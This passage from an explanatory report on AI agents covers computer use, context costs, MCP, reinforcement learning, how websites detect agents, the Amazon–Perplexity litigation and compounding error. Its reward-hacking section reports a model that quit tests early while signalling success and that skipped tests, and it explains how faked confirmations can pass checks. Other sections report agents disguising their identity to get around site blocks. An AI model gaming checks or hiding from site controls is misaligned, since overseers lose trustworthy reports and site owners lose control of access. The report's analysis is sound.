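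The two numbers count pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot, first across and then down. A scaffold often shrinks the screenshot before sending it, so it has to convert the model's coordinates to match the real screen. If it shrank a 2,560 by 1,600 pixel display to half its width and height, the click at (640, 412) belongs at (1280, 824) on the real screen. Without the conversion, the click would land too far up and to the left.

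Producing these coordinates was the hard part. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, called this ability the most important new feature of the model Anthropic released that October, because earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably identify where on a screenshot to click. Anthropic had trained the model to count pixels accurately, using only a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. To the company's surprise, the skill quickly carried over to other software.

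By 2026 the tool had grown to 17 actions, including dragging and zooming in to read small text, both of which gave the 2024 model trouble. The model can also request several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, instead of needing a separate call for each. The scaffold runs them in order and stops if one fails, because typed text goes wherever the previous click put the cursor. Anthropic notes that a single reply can now complete a whole operation, so a developer who wants a person to confirm important actions has to put the check before each action, not just before each reply.

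Computer use takes more steps than a direct tool call, and each step has more chances for error. When a direct tool call fails, it returns an explicit error message, but a click that misses its button usually produces a screenshot much like the one before, and the model has to work out what went wrong.

### What a series of still images misses

While a person filling in the form sees the screen continuously, an agent sees one screenshot, spends several seconds computing a reply, acts, waits and then sees another. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) puts the usual interval at three to five seconds. The agent misses any message that appears and vanishes within that interval, as well as video, animation and all sound. If the shop's page shows "photo too large" for two seconds and then returns to the form, the next screenshot shows the form with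 no photo attached and no explanation.

Li and Shi assembled 100 browser tasks that involve this kind of content. In one, a panel rotates through five customer reviews, and the agent has to count how many contain the word "excellent", although no single screenshot shows more than one review. They added a layer of software that captures extra images between steps, transcribes speech and has the model briefly describe what it sees. With the layer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 38 completed tasks to 82, and GPT-5.4 went from 37 to 57.

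Some of this improvement came from the layer's better organised account of the page, which includes a list of its elements, rather than from seeing more. That account alone let Claude complete 19 of the 44 extra tasks. Li and Shi overstate their case when they call their tasks unsolvable from static screenshots, because agents limited to periodic screenshots solved more than a third of them. Extra images can also hurt performance. Gemini 3 Flash completed 45 tasks with the full layer and 57 when the testers left out the images and kept the text. In browser games, the extra processing slowed the agents down and their scores tended to fall.

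A picture can also go out of date while the model is working on it. In the kettle example, a "session expired" box might open just before the agent clicks "Submit" and receive the click instead. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 6.5 seconds between looking and acting on OSWorld, the test of everyday computer tasks. Scaffolds typically add a fixed pause after each action so the page can load. A longer pause makes the next picture less likely to show a half-loaded page, but it can waste time. The pause ranges from zero to ten seconds in the official OSWorld scripts.

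Su and colleagues address this with a second, much smaller model that watches the screen all the time. It can interrupt the main model's reasoning when something new appears, cancel an action whose target has disappeared, and wake the agent as soon as a page stops changing. The only clear benefit so far is speed. On 100 OSWorld tasks, the second model cut the time spent on everything other than reasoning by a third, while the success rate stayed about the same (68.0%, against 66.3% without it). On 49 tasks with changing web pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a difference of about two tasks.

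### The cost of a long history

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends the entire history each time, and the model processes it again from the beginning.

Suppose each step adds k tokens to the history, counting the model's reply and the tool's result together. At the first step the model reads k tokens, at the second 2k, and at step n it reads nk. The total is

k + 2k + … + nk = k · n(n + 1) / 2.

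The model rereads the accumulated history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 50-step job requires it to read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens, even though the finished history contains only 100,000. Doubling the job to 100 steps raises the total to 10.1 million, about four times as much. These totals exclude the standing instructions and tool list, which the model also rereads at every step.

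#### Caching

Providers reduce this computation by storing its results for text the model has already read. If a new request starts with exactly the same text as the previous one, the model processes only what follows that text. In the example, that means about 2,000 new tokens a step, or 100,000 in all. Bolin describes the resulting growth as linear instead of quadratic, which is a fair approximation. The model still has to take the stored history into account for each new token, so later steps require somewhat more computation than early ones.

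The new prompt has to match the cached text exactly from the first token onwards. Changing the tool list in the middle of a job makes the stored work useless, because the tools come near the beginning. An early version of Codex lost the benefit of the cache just because it listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order. When the user changes a setting partway through, Codex now leaves the earlier text untouched and adds a message about the change at the end.

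#### Summarising

Caching saves computation but doesn't shorten the history, so the context window still fills up. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which developers call compaction. Originally the user had to type a command to start this, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. Codex now does it automatically, and the shorter version includes an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can decode.

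If the scaffold in the 50-step example condensed the history to 2,000 tokens after every ten steps, the model would read roughly 0.7 million tokens instead of 2.55 million, including what it reads to write the summaries. But the agent loses whatever the summary omits. If a summary of the kettle job mentions "the return" but omits the order number, the agent could have to search the mailbox again, or could open the March receipt. When the summary is encrypted, the user also cannot read it to find out why the agent forgot something.

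#### Memory files

An agent can also write notes to a file and reopen it later, as AutoGPT already did. The file takes up space in the context window only when the agent reads it, and it remains after the session ends, but it helps only if the model writes the notes.

Li and Shi's experiment gives some idea of how much notes help. Scaffolds for computer use usually drop old screenshots from the history to save space but keep the model's written descriptions. When Li and Shi had Claude write the descriptions and then deleted them, it completed 74 tasks instead of 82. They examined ten tasks that it completed only with the notes and found that earlier notes contained the decisive fact in two. In most of the others, the information was already available in the final step, and Li and Shi think the notes had helped by steering the earlier steps. That interpretation is generous, since they attributed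 three of the ten to chance.

#### Sub-agents

The fourth method is to divide the job. A central model breaks it into parts and gives each part to a sub-agent, which runs its own loop and starts with an almost empty history. The sub-agent sends only its report back to the central model. Five sub-agents taking ten steps each would read 550,000 tokens between them. If each report were 2,000 tokens long, the central model would read perhaps 30,000 more.

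Anthropic recommends this arrangement for jobs whose parts nobody can list in advance, such as a change to a program that might affect any number of files. If the programmer can list the parts beforehand, a fixed workflow is enough. Sub-agents don't have access to each other's histories. If one finds the shop's warranty while another is looking for the cheapest replacement kettle, the second won't get that information unless the central model passes it on. The central model receives only the sub-agents' reports, so it may be unable to detect that a confidently worded report is based on a page that failed to load.

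### How MCP connects a model to outside tools

The returns tool in the example belongs to the shop, while the scaffold belongs to the company that made the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the two work together without either side writing custom software for the other. The shop runs a program called an MCP server, which offers the shop's tools. The scaffold contains an MCP client, which sends requests to the server on the model's behalf.

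The exchange begins when the client sends the server a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with a name, a description and a specification of inputs for each tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification illustrates this with a weather tool that takes "City name or zip code" as its one input. The scaffold adds these entries to the list of tools it shows the model, alongside its own. The model never contacts the server directly. When it writes a call to one of the server's tools, the client sends the tool's name and inputs to the server in a second request, `tools/call`. The server runs the tool and returns the result, and the scaffold adds it to the history.

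Until 2026, a Model Context Protocol client first had to identify itself to the server in an opening exchange, and the server could assign a session number for the client to include in later requests. A large service runs many copies of its server, so these sessions either tied a client to one copy or required all the copies to share records. The version released on 28 July 2026 removed both the opening exchange and the session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's details, so any copy of the server can answer it.

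The new version also handles step 5, where the shop needed to know whether the customer wanted a refund or an exchange. The server can mark its reply "input required" and attach the question. The client then gets an answer, from the customer if necessary, and repeats the original call with the answer added. Previously the two sides had to keep a connection open while they waited. If a server has to keep information between calls, it can give the model a reference number to send back later. That number is stored in the history as ordinary text, so a careless summary could presumably leave it out.

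Servers now also return their tools in a fixed order, which prevents the kind of caching problem that Codex had.

MCP partly provides what Nwana and Ndumu found missing in 1999, when every old database needed its own translator. Someone still has to write a server for each service, but any agent that supports the standard can then use it. Nwana and Ndumu also asked for a shared vocabulary, which now comes from the model's ability to read plain English descriptions. A vague description can therefore lead the model to use the wrong tool or give it the wrong inputs, even when every message follows the standard. The standard also doesn't limit what a tool does once the client has called it. Bolin points out that the sandbox in Codex covers only Codex's own tool for running commands, and that MCP servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

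Anthropic no longer controls MCP. It donated the protocol in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. By July 2026, the project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, but automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of users.

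### Training on whole attempts

AutoGPT gave instructions to GPT-4, a model that had already been trained. That training had taught GPT-4 to continue text and to give answers that people rated highly, which is different from completing a fifty-step job. Better scaffolds (the software around the model) helped, but a model prone to poor choices would still make them with any scaffold.

Yao and colleagues had already tried a modest form of training in 2022, collecting 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in a correct answer and training smaller models to reproduce them. After this training, a model with 8 billion parameters did better than any of the prompting methods on a model nearly eight times its size. But a model trained by imitation learns only from runs that somebody can already produce, and it learns nothing from failed runs. Yao and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as a next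 step.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the choices in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. For the kettle example, developers might build an imitation shop with a mailbox, a website and a database of orders. The model tries the job several times from the same starting point. After each attempt, a program checks the database and gives a reward of 1 if it finds a refund request for order 48213, or 0 if it doesn't. Nobody has to write down the correct steps or judge the ones the model took.

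A reward of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy task almost every attempt earns it. The training process needs to know whether an attempt was better than the model's usual performance. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek calculated this for its reasoning model R1. For each task the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt receives a score called its advantage:

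advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts at the kettle task succeed, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a failed one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model in proportion to these numbers, but limits how much the model can change in one update.

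If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need many tasks that the model completes some of the time. Rarer successes get larger advantages, about +2.65 when only one attempt in eight succeeds. That advantage applies to everything the model did in the attempt, so if it opened the wrong receipt and then recovered, training reinforces the mistake along with the recovery. This effect should shrink over many attempts, since opening the wrong receipt will be more common in attempts that fail.

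DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, where a program can check the answer. R1 did not use tools, but developers have since applied the method to agents. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 prompts for training on agent tasks. The leading American companies publish much less about their training, so their methods are hard to compare with DeepSeek's.

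Some parts of current agents learn differently. Su and colleagues trained the small model that watches the screen on recordings of an agent at work. They took answers to questions about the screen from a larger model, and used later moments in the recording to determine whether a page had finished loading. When the recording could settle a question, such as whether anything on the screen had changed, they used it over the larger model's answer.

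### Passing the check without doing the task

The reward measures whether an attempt passed the check, and the check is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns during training to pass the check in a way that defeats the check's purpose.

If the program in the artificial shop checked the customer's mailbox for a confirmation e-mail instead of inspecting the database, an agent could pass by returning the wrong item, which also produces a confirmation. If it can send mail, it could also pass by writing the e-mail itself. The formula would reward these attempts just like an honest refund, and may even favour them. When a task is too hard for the model to do properly, seven honest attempts fail, and the one that fakes the e-mail receives the full +2.65. Even if the model finds the shortcut only once, by accident and with no intention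 to deceive, training makes it more likely to take the shortcut again.

Real training runs have produced shortcuts of this kind. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that was learning to write programs that had to pass a set of tests. It learned to make the program quit before all the tests had run and send the signal that normally means success. It also learned to skip tests. Both tricks worked across many tasks, so they spread through the training run.

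The developers of the artificial shop could improve the check by inspecting the database, comparing the order number, confirming that nothing else in the account has changed and keeping the agent away from the checking program. Each addition closes a shortcut that somebody has thought of. But a longer and stronger training run gives the model more chances to find unanticipated ones, and a more capable model can find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss.

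Many jobs, such as writing a firm but polite complaint letter, have no result that a program can check. Developers can have a second model grade the letter, but the first model then learns to write whatever earns a high grade. DeepSeek avoided learned graders when it trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, on reasoning problems, because it found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs. ChemCrow's automatic grader missed an improvement in the chemistry that human chemists saw clearly. If that grader had supplied the reward, training would have done little to favor correct chemistry over chemistry that merely read well.

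## How agents use websites and how websites respond

When an agent opens a shop's returns page, the shop's server receives an ordinary request that doesn't include the user's goal or the model's reasoning. The shop's staff can only infer from a few clues whether a person, an agent or some other program sent it, and many agents leave the same clues as a person using Chrome.

### What a website receives

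Every request arrives with an IP address, the number the server sends its reply to. Public registers show which organisation controls each block of addresses, so a site can usually tell a data centre from a household broadband connection.

The request also carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or program. For example, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data puts "GPTBot" in this line. But the sender can put any name there. Known Agents warns in *What is PerplexityBot* that a crawler's name in a server's log doesn't prove that crawler made the visit. Website staff can check by comparing the visitor's IP address with the crawler operator's list of addresses, if the operator publishes one.

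A visitor's behaviour can also help a site identify it. A simple crawler downloads text and follows links, often quickly, without running the code that makes a page interactive. Agents usually work through a full browser, which runs that code and stays logged in from one page to the next. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*, some browser services that agents use can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites set to keep programs out. TollBit helps publishers charge AI companies for access, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

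The AI search company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that runs on the user's computer, so the sites it visits receive a household IP address. Comet shares code with Chrome, and TollBit found that it also sends Chrome's user-agent string. Other developers rent cloud browsers from companies such as Browserbase. These also identify as standard browsers, and in TollBit's view, publishers cannot distinguish them from human visitors.

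Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agent products at the end of 2025 and found that only seven published stable user-agent strings and IP addresses that a site could check. Six explicitly used Chrome-like user-agent strings with residential or local IP addresses. One developer, Browser Use, advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

Disclosure to people was no better documented. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with an AI. Their summary that most agents don't disclose their nature goes further than this evidence. They didn't test how the products behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose it in practice. Companies that sell tools for building agents generally leave disclosure to the businesses that deploy them, so the same product might identify itself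 as an AI at one business and not at another.

### Whether robots.txt binds an agent

Website owners can tell crawlers which pages to leave alone by placing a text file named robots.txt at a fixed location on the site. A simple one might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
```

Under the first rule, GPTBot should stay away from the whole site. Under the second, every other crawler should avoid the account pages. A cooperative crawler downloads this file first and follows the rules that apply to it, but the server still delivers the pages to a program that ignores the rules. The method dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022. According to the standard, the rules apply to "crawlers" and are not a way of authorising access.

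AI companies now run several kinds of program that visit websites. The network company Akamai sorts them by purpose in Akamai's *AI Pulse*:

| Kind | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | Collects pages for training models | GPTBot, ClaudeBot |
| Search crawler | Indexes pages for AI search | OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot |
| Fetcher | Gets particular pages to answer a user's request | ChatGPT-User, Perplexity-User |
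| Agent | Completes a task for a user | ChatGPT-Agent, GoogleAgent-Mariner |

OpenAI's search and training crawlers have separate names, so a publisher can allow the search crawler and block the training crawler. Hardly anyone disputes that robots.txt applies to both. People disagree about whether it also applies to fetchers and agents, which visit a page in response to a user's request.

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots* (2025) contrasts assistants that act for a user with the bots of the early web, which indexed sites, checked links or scraped data under rules set by the sites' owners. The company argues that a customer who may read a page may also ask someone to read it for her and report back, whether that is a human assistant or a program. Perplexity therefore considers the visit the customer's own and says rules for crawlers don't apply to it.

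This analogy works best when the user names the page. If she asks a general question and the software chooses twenty pages to read, she hasn't decided to visit any of them, and the software behaves more like a crawler. Publishers also object that they pay to serve the page while the user reads a summary elsewhere and never sees their advertisements. But a person with an ad blocker doesn't see the advertisements either, and robots.txt has never applied to her. The standard was written for programs that roam the web, so its wording doesn't settle what software may do for one person.

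Perplexity published its argument in response to an accusation by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and sells them tools for blocking bots. In August 2025, Corral, Singhal and colleagues reported in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Perplexity first visited sites under its declared name and, when blocked, sent requests with a changed user-agent string and from different networks. Some of this traffic ignored robots.txt, and some never downloaded the file.

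Cloudflare had tested this on newly registered domains that no search engine had indexed, using a robots.txt file to ask all bots to stay out. When its staff asked Perplexity about the domains, the answers included details of their content. ChatGPT stopped at the robots.txt file in the same test. Since the domains were new and unlisted, this is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages whose owner had refused access. It is weaker evidence about who sent each disguised request across the rest of the web. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase's customers for Perplexity's.

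Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* fairly criticizes Perplexity for mostly reframing the accusation by describing the visits as fetching results for users in real time. Even if an agent should be treated like a human assistant, that only supports reading a page despite robots.txt, not coming back under another name after the site has refused.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

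Amazon objects to Comet shopping in customers' accounts, which are password-protected and which crawlers don't normally enter. When a user asks Comet's assistant to find a product on Amazon, the software takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions on where to go next, and the browser on her computer carries them out. According to the record before the appeals court, only her browser exchanged data with Amazon.

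Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to keep out agents that "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

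In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but "without authorization by Amazon". By this reasoning, a customer's permission is not enough for an agent to enter her account.

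The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" as meaning a person. It treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user, whose browser contacted Amazon, had accessed the site. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. They did not decide whose permission counts. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September.

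The ruling is narrow because it depends on where the requests came from. An agent that visits Amazon from its developer's own servers might get a different result, even if the customer's request and the purchase were identical. The court also left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite a precedent in which such terms mattered. The data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn under the same hacking law, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

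If the user is the one who accesses the site, she may also be the one who breaks its rules. In comments accompanying McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. He sees no easy answer. People could get into legal trouble for not checking a site's terms before an ordinary visit if courts enforce every site's terms, but without enforcement, a site that has clearly refused agents has no legal way to enforce that refusal.

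Amazon changed its approach on September 20, when it began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users got a pop-up that cited Amazon's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's complaints, which include that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords without being able to view them. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in its view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon is refusing only other companies' agents, since its own shopping assistant, Rufus, can buy things automatically.

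The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and accused it of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon try to prove its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Those claims could matter a good deal if the mobile version contacts Amazon differently from the desktop browser, because the August decision rested on how the desktop version connects.

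### Signed requests

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves raises a practical problem, since any program can copy a user-agent string. An internet standard named HTTP Message Signatures, or RFC 9421, provides a way to sign a request so that a website can check who sent it. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, only ChatGPT Agent used it. The process has five steps:

1. OpenAI creates a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own domain.
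2. Before the agent requests a page, OpenAI's software selects the parts of the request to sign, such as the site's name and the page's location. It adds the time, an expiry time and a label for the key.
3. The software arranges these items in a fixed order and computes a signature from them with the private key. It sends the signature along with the request.
4. The website obtains the public key from OpenAI's domain and puts together the same items from the request it received.
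5. The website uses the public key to check the signature against those items. The check fails if anybody has changed one of them, or if the signer used a different private key.

The added lines in the request might look like this:

```
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path");
    created=1791331200;expires=1791331260;keyid="agent-key-1"
Signature: sig1=:(encoded signature):
```

Here "@authority" stands for the site's name and "@method" for the type of request, such as reading a page or submitting a form. The two times are given in seconds and differ by 60, so the signature is valid for one minute. RFC 9421 doesn't specify where a site should look for the public key. Web Bot Auth, a proposed extension for bots and agents, adds a line naming the operator's domain so that the site can find the key.

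A valid signature proves that someone holding OpenAI's private key signed those parts of the request, for that site, within the stated time. An impostor can copy "ChatGPT-Agent" into a user-agent string but can't produce the signature without the key. The signature also works from any IP address, so the operator doesn't have to keep its published list of addresses up to date.

The proof covers only the signed parts. If the agent submits a form and the operator hasn't signed a digest of the form's contents (a short code computed from them), someone who intercepts the request could alter the form without invalidating the signature. An interceptor could also resend an exact copy before the minute is up, unless each request contains a number that the site accepts only once.

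An agent's signatures also don't show whether the customer asked for the purchase or whether hostile text on another page diverted the agent. The signatures are valid even when the agent buys the wrong product.

Signing is voluntary, and it can work against an agent's developer, because a site that recognises an agent can limit or refuse it as well as serve it. Perplexity's agent could enter Amazon's store partly because Amazon couldn't identify it, and a signature would have made it easy to block. Developers therefore have a good reason to sign where sites give signed agents easier access, but little reason where sites block them. If Amazon's description of Muse is right, a large company could still release an agent in September 2026 without identifying it to the sites it visits.

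### How much traffic comes from agents

The lack of identification also makes agents hard to count. A site can count visits from programs that identify themselves as ChatGPT-Agent, but it will probably count an agent in a browser like Comet as a human visitor. It can also overcount agents, because a scraper can use an agent's name.

Broader figures for AI traffic are a poor measure of agent activity. Akamai reports that evasive scrapers, programs that collect content while hiding what they are, generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots. Those AI bots include training crawlers, search crawlers and fetchers as well as agents, so a site could have heavy AI traffic without any agent filling in a form. They are also only the bots that identify themselves openly, and some of the evasive scrapers may well be run for AI companies.

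Adobe Analytics reported that AI-referred traffic to US retail sites was 393% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This counts visits that began with a link in an AI service, presumably clicked by a person in most cases. These visits led to a purchase about 42% more often than visits from other sources, compared with 38% less often a year earlier. The figures can help a shop judge whether AI recommendations matter, but they measure how people find shops rather than how agents use websites, and the growth rate doesn't give AI's share of all visits.

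Payments may be easier to count. The Chinese payment company Alipay claimed more than 120 million transactions in one week through its AI payment service, which customers of Alibaba's Qwen chatbot have used to order food and drinks. The figure covers purchases inside a group of connected services, where the agent doesn't need to pass for a human visitor. It also doesn't measure how much the agent decided, which is very little when a customer names a drink and confirms the order.

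### How agents deal with each other

Some companies give agents a separate interface instead of having them operate pages designed for people. One option is MCP, which gives an agent a tool to use. Another is Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets an agent pass a job to another agent that works out its own steps. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June.

Suppose the kettle shop runs an agent for returns. It publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what the agent can do, where to send messages and how other agents can prove their identity. The customer's agent reads the card, logs in using one of the listed methods and asks for a refund on order 48213. The shop's agent opens a task and reports its progress. If it needs a photograph, it marks the task as waiting for input, and the customer's agent sends one or asks the customer for it. When the shop's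 agent finishes, it returns the result, such as a postage label.

Neither agent can see the other's instructions, tools or reasoning. This lets companies cooperate without revealing how their systems work, but the customer's agent has to rely on what the shop's agent reports. If the shop's agent marks the refund as complete when it isn't, both agents have still followed the protocol, so the customer's agent would have to check her account to confirm the refund.

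More than 100 technology companies had announced support for A2A by the time the Linux Foundation took it over, but its use in finished products was much more limited. Of the 30 products Staufer and colleagues studied, six supported A2A by the end of 2025, all of them platforms for businesses. Far more supported MCP.

### How an agent pays

An agent that has a customer's card number could spend up to the card's limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, instead uses signed records, called mandates, of what the customer has agreed to. Mandates use the same kind of key pair as a signed web request.

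Suppose the customer wants a replacement kettle and won't be there when her agent buys it. She approves an intent mandate for one kettle, from either of two shops, for no more than $40 including delivery, by Friday. Her device signs the mandate. The agent finds a kettle for $36, but the $6 delivery charge brings the total to $42, which is outside the mandate. It then finds one for $31 with the same delivery charge, and the total of $37 is within the limit.

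The shop lists the exact items and price, which become the cart mandate. If the customer were present, she would approve this final cart herself. A payment mandate then links her approval to the payment and can alert the bank or card company that an agent took part. If she later disputes the charge, the records show what she authorised and what the shop sold.

These limits work only if software outside the agent enforces them. If the shop or the payment company rejects anything over the signed limit, a model that misreads "$40" can't spend $400. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions depends on the model following it. Some requests are also hard to enforce this way. A program can compare prices and dates, but it can't easily tell whether a kettle is quiet, so a noisy one that costs $37 would pass every check even if the customer had asked for a quiet one.

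AP2 doesn't cover the whole purchase. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, through which an agent can look up products, fill a cart and check out. In January 2026, Google introduced its own shopping protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol. All three protocols require the shop's cooperation, so they don't help a customer who wants her agent to use a shop that refuses agents.

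### Accounts that agents appear to run

Agents also post on social media, where readers often can't tell how much of an account's activity a person directed. Truth Terminal, an account on X that became famous in 2024, is an early example. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand developer, had trained a language model partly on long conversations between chatbots, and the model wrote the account's posts. Many of them promoted a joke religion based on an old, obscene internet picture. In July 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent the account $50,000 in bitcoin.

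In October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency named after the joke, and Truth Terminal promoted it. The coins' combined market value passed $1 billion the following month. The model wrote posts, Ayrey vetted them, somebody else created the coin, and human traders and their trading programs bought it, so the AI did not make a fortune by itself, as people often say. On the scale from L1 to L5, an account whose owner approves its posts is at most L4. The episode is better evidence that a model's text can move a speculative market than that a model can run a business.

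OpenClaw, a free scaffold written by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, gave its users' agents much more freedom. It runs on a person's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can also act at set times without a new request. In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site on which only agents were supposed to post. Staufer and colleagues write that OpenClaw and Moltbook brought AI agents more attention and concern than ever before.

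A person had to set up an agent and tell it to join Moltbook. The agent could then return every few hours, read other posts and write replies that nobody had dictated. Agents appeared to found a religion, discuss whether they were conscious and complain about their owners. Readers took some of these posts as signs that the agents were developing aims of their own.

In early 2026, the security company Wiz found that outsiders could access the database of Moltbook, a site where AI agents post. The database listed about 1.5 million registered agents belonging to roughly 17,000 people. Moltbook had no reliable way to check that an AI had written a post, and a person could publish one directly by sending a simple command. Owners could also tell their agents what to write about, or give them characters that made dramatic posts likely.

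In some of the exchanges, one model was probably responding to another's text, as it appeared to be, with no person involved at that moment. Even those exchanges are weak evidence that the agents had aims of their own, because language models learn from a lot of fiction about machines that become conscious, and a forum full of similar posts prompts more of them. To separate the agents' choices from their owners', a researcher would need each agent's standing instructions and the log of its tool calls, which public posts don't include.

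## Why agents fail on long tasks and how reliability is measured

The kettle return took eight steps, but some jobs people now give to agents take hundreds. An agent that rarely gets a step wrong can still fail most of those jobs, because every step is another chance to make a mistake.

### Compounding error

Suppose a job has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the whole job. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next. The agent then completes the job with probability

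p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

In a ten-step demonstration, an agent with 99% success per step looks nearly as good as one with 99.9%. Over 500 steps, the first would complete the job less than 1% of the time and the second about 61%. The chance of completion falls to one half at about 69 steps for the first agent and 693 for the second, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

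The formula is useful as a warning but predicts success rates poorly, partly because agents can often repair their mistakes. At step 5 of the kettle return, the model left out a required choice, received an error message and tried again. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the agent completes a 100-step job 90% of the time instead of 37%.

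To recover from a mistake, an agent has to detect it and be able to undo it. Devin worked for over a day without detecting that its Railway deployment was impossible, and Claude could not undo the click that lost Anthropic's demonstration footage. Undetected mistakes also violate the assumption that errors are independent, because they stay in the history and the model bases later choices on them.

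Difficulty also varies, which can make the actual success rate higher or lower than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent doing a 100-step job always gets 99 of the steps right and gets the remaining one right half the time. Its average success rate per step is 99.5%, so the formula predicts that it will complete the job 61% of the time, but it does so only 50% of the time.

Suppose an agent handles equal numbers of two kinds of 100-step job, with a 99.9% chance of success per step on familiar jobs and 98.1% on unfamiliar ones. The average is 99% per step, so the formula predicts that the agent will complete 37% of its jobs. It actually completes 90% of the familiar jobs and 15% of the unfamiliar ones, or 53% overall.

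Multiplying probabilities can also mislead a company that adds a second agent to catch errors. If two agents each miss 10% of faulty refunds, and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. In the worst case, the second agent misses the same refunds as the first, and 10% still get through.

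### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The number of steps is a poor unit for comparing agents, because one agent may click ten times where another makes a single tool call.

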